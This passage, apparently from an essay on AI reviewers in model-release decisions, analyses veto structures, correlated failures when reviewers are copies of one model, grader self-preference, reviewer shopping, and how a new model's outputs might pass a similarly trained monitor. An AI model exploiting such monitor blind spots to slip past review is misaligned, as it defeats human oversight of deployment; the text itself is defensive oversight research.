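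Individual vetoes close the gap for false approvals but not for false blocks. If Amara wrongly refuses a safe model at the first step, neither she nor anyone else ever had the power to guarantee its release. (She did end its last chance, which Mohsen and Naumov treat as a separate kind of responsibility.)

The proofs also assume that agents act one at a time and that everyone knows which outcomes are harmful. In a deployment review, the reviewers are trying to find out whether release would be harmful. The result is about how power is distributed and doesn't ensure that anyone uses it well. Boris may have the power to stop an unsafe model but approve it because he thinks it is safe.

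Another problem arises when AI reviewers are copies of the same model. Two-oversight is meant to protect against one rogue agent, because a second can still prevent the harm. Two copies count as two agents in the proof, but a flaw in the model could make both fail on the same case.

### Updates, reputation and removal

An AI reviewer can change overnight, whereas a human board changes slowly, especially if its members serve staggered terms. One update also changes the vote of every copy. If Larkfield's safety team, its board and a government agency all rely on the same model, the update changes the judgement at all three veto points. At section 4's error rates, three independent reviewers in a chain would approve 0.8% of unsafe models, but three copies of the same reviewer would approve 20%. A body could require its AI reviewers to stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one,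 though it would then depend on the supplier to keep the old version available.

Human reviewers also have reputations to protect (see section 4), and they can resign publicly, as members of Axon's ethics board did. An AI reviewer has no obvious equivalent. The company that supplies it has a reputation, but may be Larkfield's competitor or Larkfield itself.

Larkfield's own model would be a particularly bad choice of reviewer. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right but 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Excluding a developer's own models wouldn't fully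 solve this, since the bias extended to similar models from other companies.

Kim and colleagues found a related problem with using one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted errors they shared, and underrated more accurate ones because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A reviewer weaker than the model it judges could therefore produce false blocks as well as false approvals.

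As argued in Section 1, nobody should be able to dismiss a reviewer over a vote. That protection is hard to give an AI system, because whoever runs it can change its instructions or swap it for another model without formally removing a reviewer. Larkfield could privately try ten models and appoint the one that approves its release. To prevent this, the human reviewers or a regulator would need to choose the model and its instructions, and keep a record of every run so that nobody could repeat a review until they got the answer they wanted. The rule should still allow replacing a model that performs poorly on cases where the correct decision is known, but forbid replacing one because of its vote on a pending release.

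It is harder still for an AI reviewer to represent patients. If the hospital's patients bear part of the risk, they have a claim to help decide how much is acceptable. An AI system could be told to speak for them, but they didn't choose it and can't vote it out. It may also misrepresent them in the same way each time, so running it repeatedly may not correct the errors. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) examined models that vote on behalf of individual people. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of those people, and using five runs instead of one made no detectable difference to the errors for the worst-represented group. An AI reviewer could help summarise what patients say they want, but a patient should hold the seat.

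### Testing reviewers before they vote

The best argument for AI reviewers is that a body can test them on thousands of known cases before giving them any authority. Nobody could ask a human reviewer to judge 3,000 old cases before joining the board, or to judge them again after each new instruction. If an AI reviewer judges 3,000 representative unsafe cases and approves none of them, the rate at which it approves unsafe cases is probably below 0.1%. The same result on 40 such cases, more than most human reviewers would ever face, would show only that the rate is probably below about 7%.

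Tests can also help a body choose its voting rule. Li and Hai used the votes of 28 language models on four tasks to estimate how often the models err together, then chose the number of approvals that would minimise expected losses. Their method predicted the losses on cases that hadn't been used to make the estimates. A human board has to guess these quantities, as section 4 did for Larkfield.

But tests are more useful for choosing reviewers than for correcting the votes of a bad panel. Kohli tried established ways to weight the nine models' votes, including one that used the right answers to set the weights. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues found that about 100 trusted examples could help choose among voting methods, but on eight new datasets their procedure selected ordinary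 majority voting every time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote couldn't identify which one.

It is also hard to test an AI reviewer on deployment decisions, because there are few known cases. There have been perhaps a few dozen major releases, and for most of them nobody can say whether a refusal would have been right. Larkfield could test an AI reviewer on thousands of transcripts in which experts agree that a model did or didn't help with a pathogen, but it couldn't assemble a comparable set of models that did or didn't cause a disaster.

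The new model may also differ from everything in the test set. It might write transcripts that look harmless to the AI reviewer because the two learned from similar data, and a high score on the test set wouldn't reveal this. Larkfield could have Boris and Amara read a random sample of the transcripts the AI reviewer passed, including those it rated as entirely safe. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, up to about 1% of the passed transcripts could still be dangerous, which is about 2,000 if the AI reviewer passed nearly all 200,000. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, that wouldn't justify relying on the AI reviewer's approval alone.
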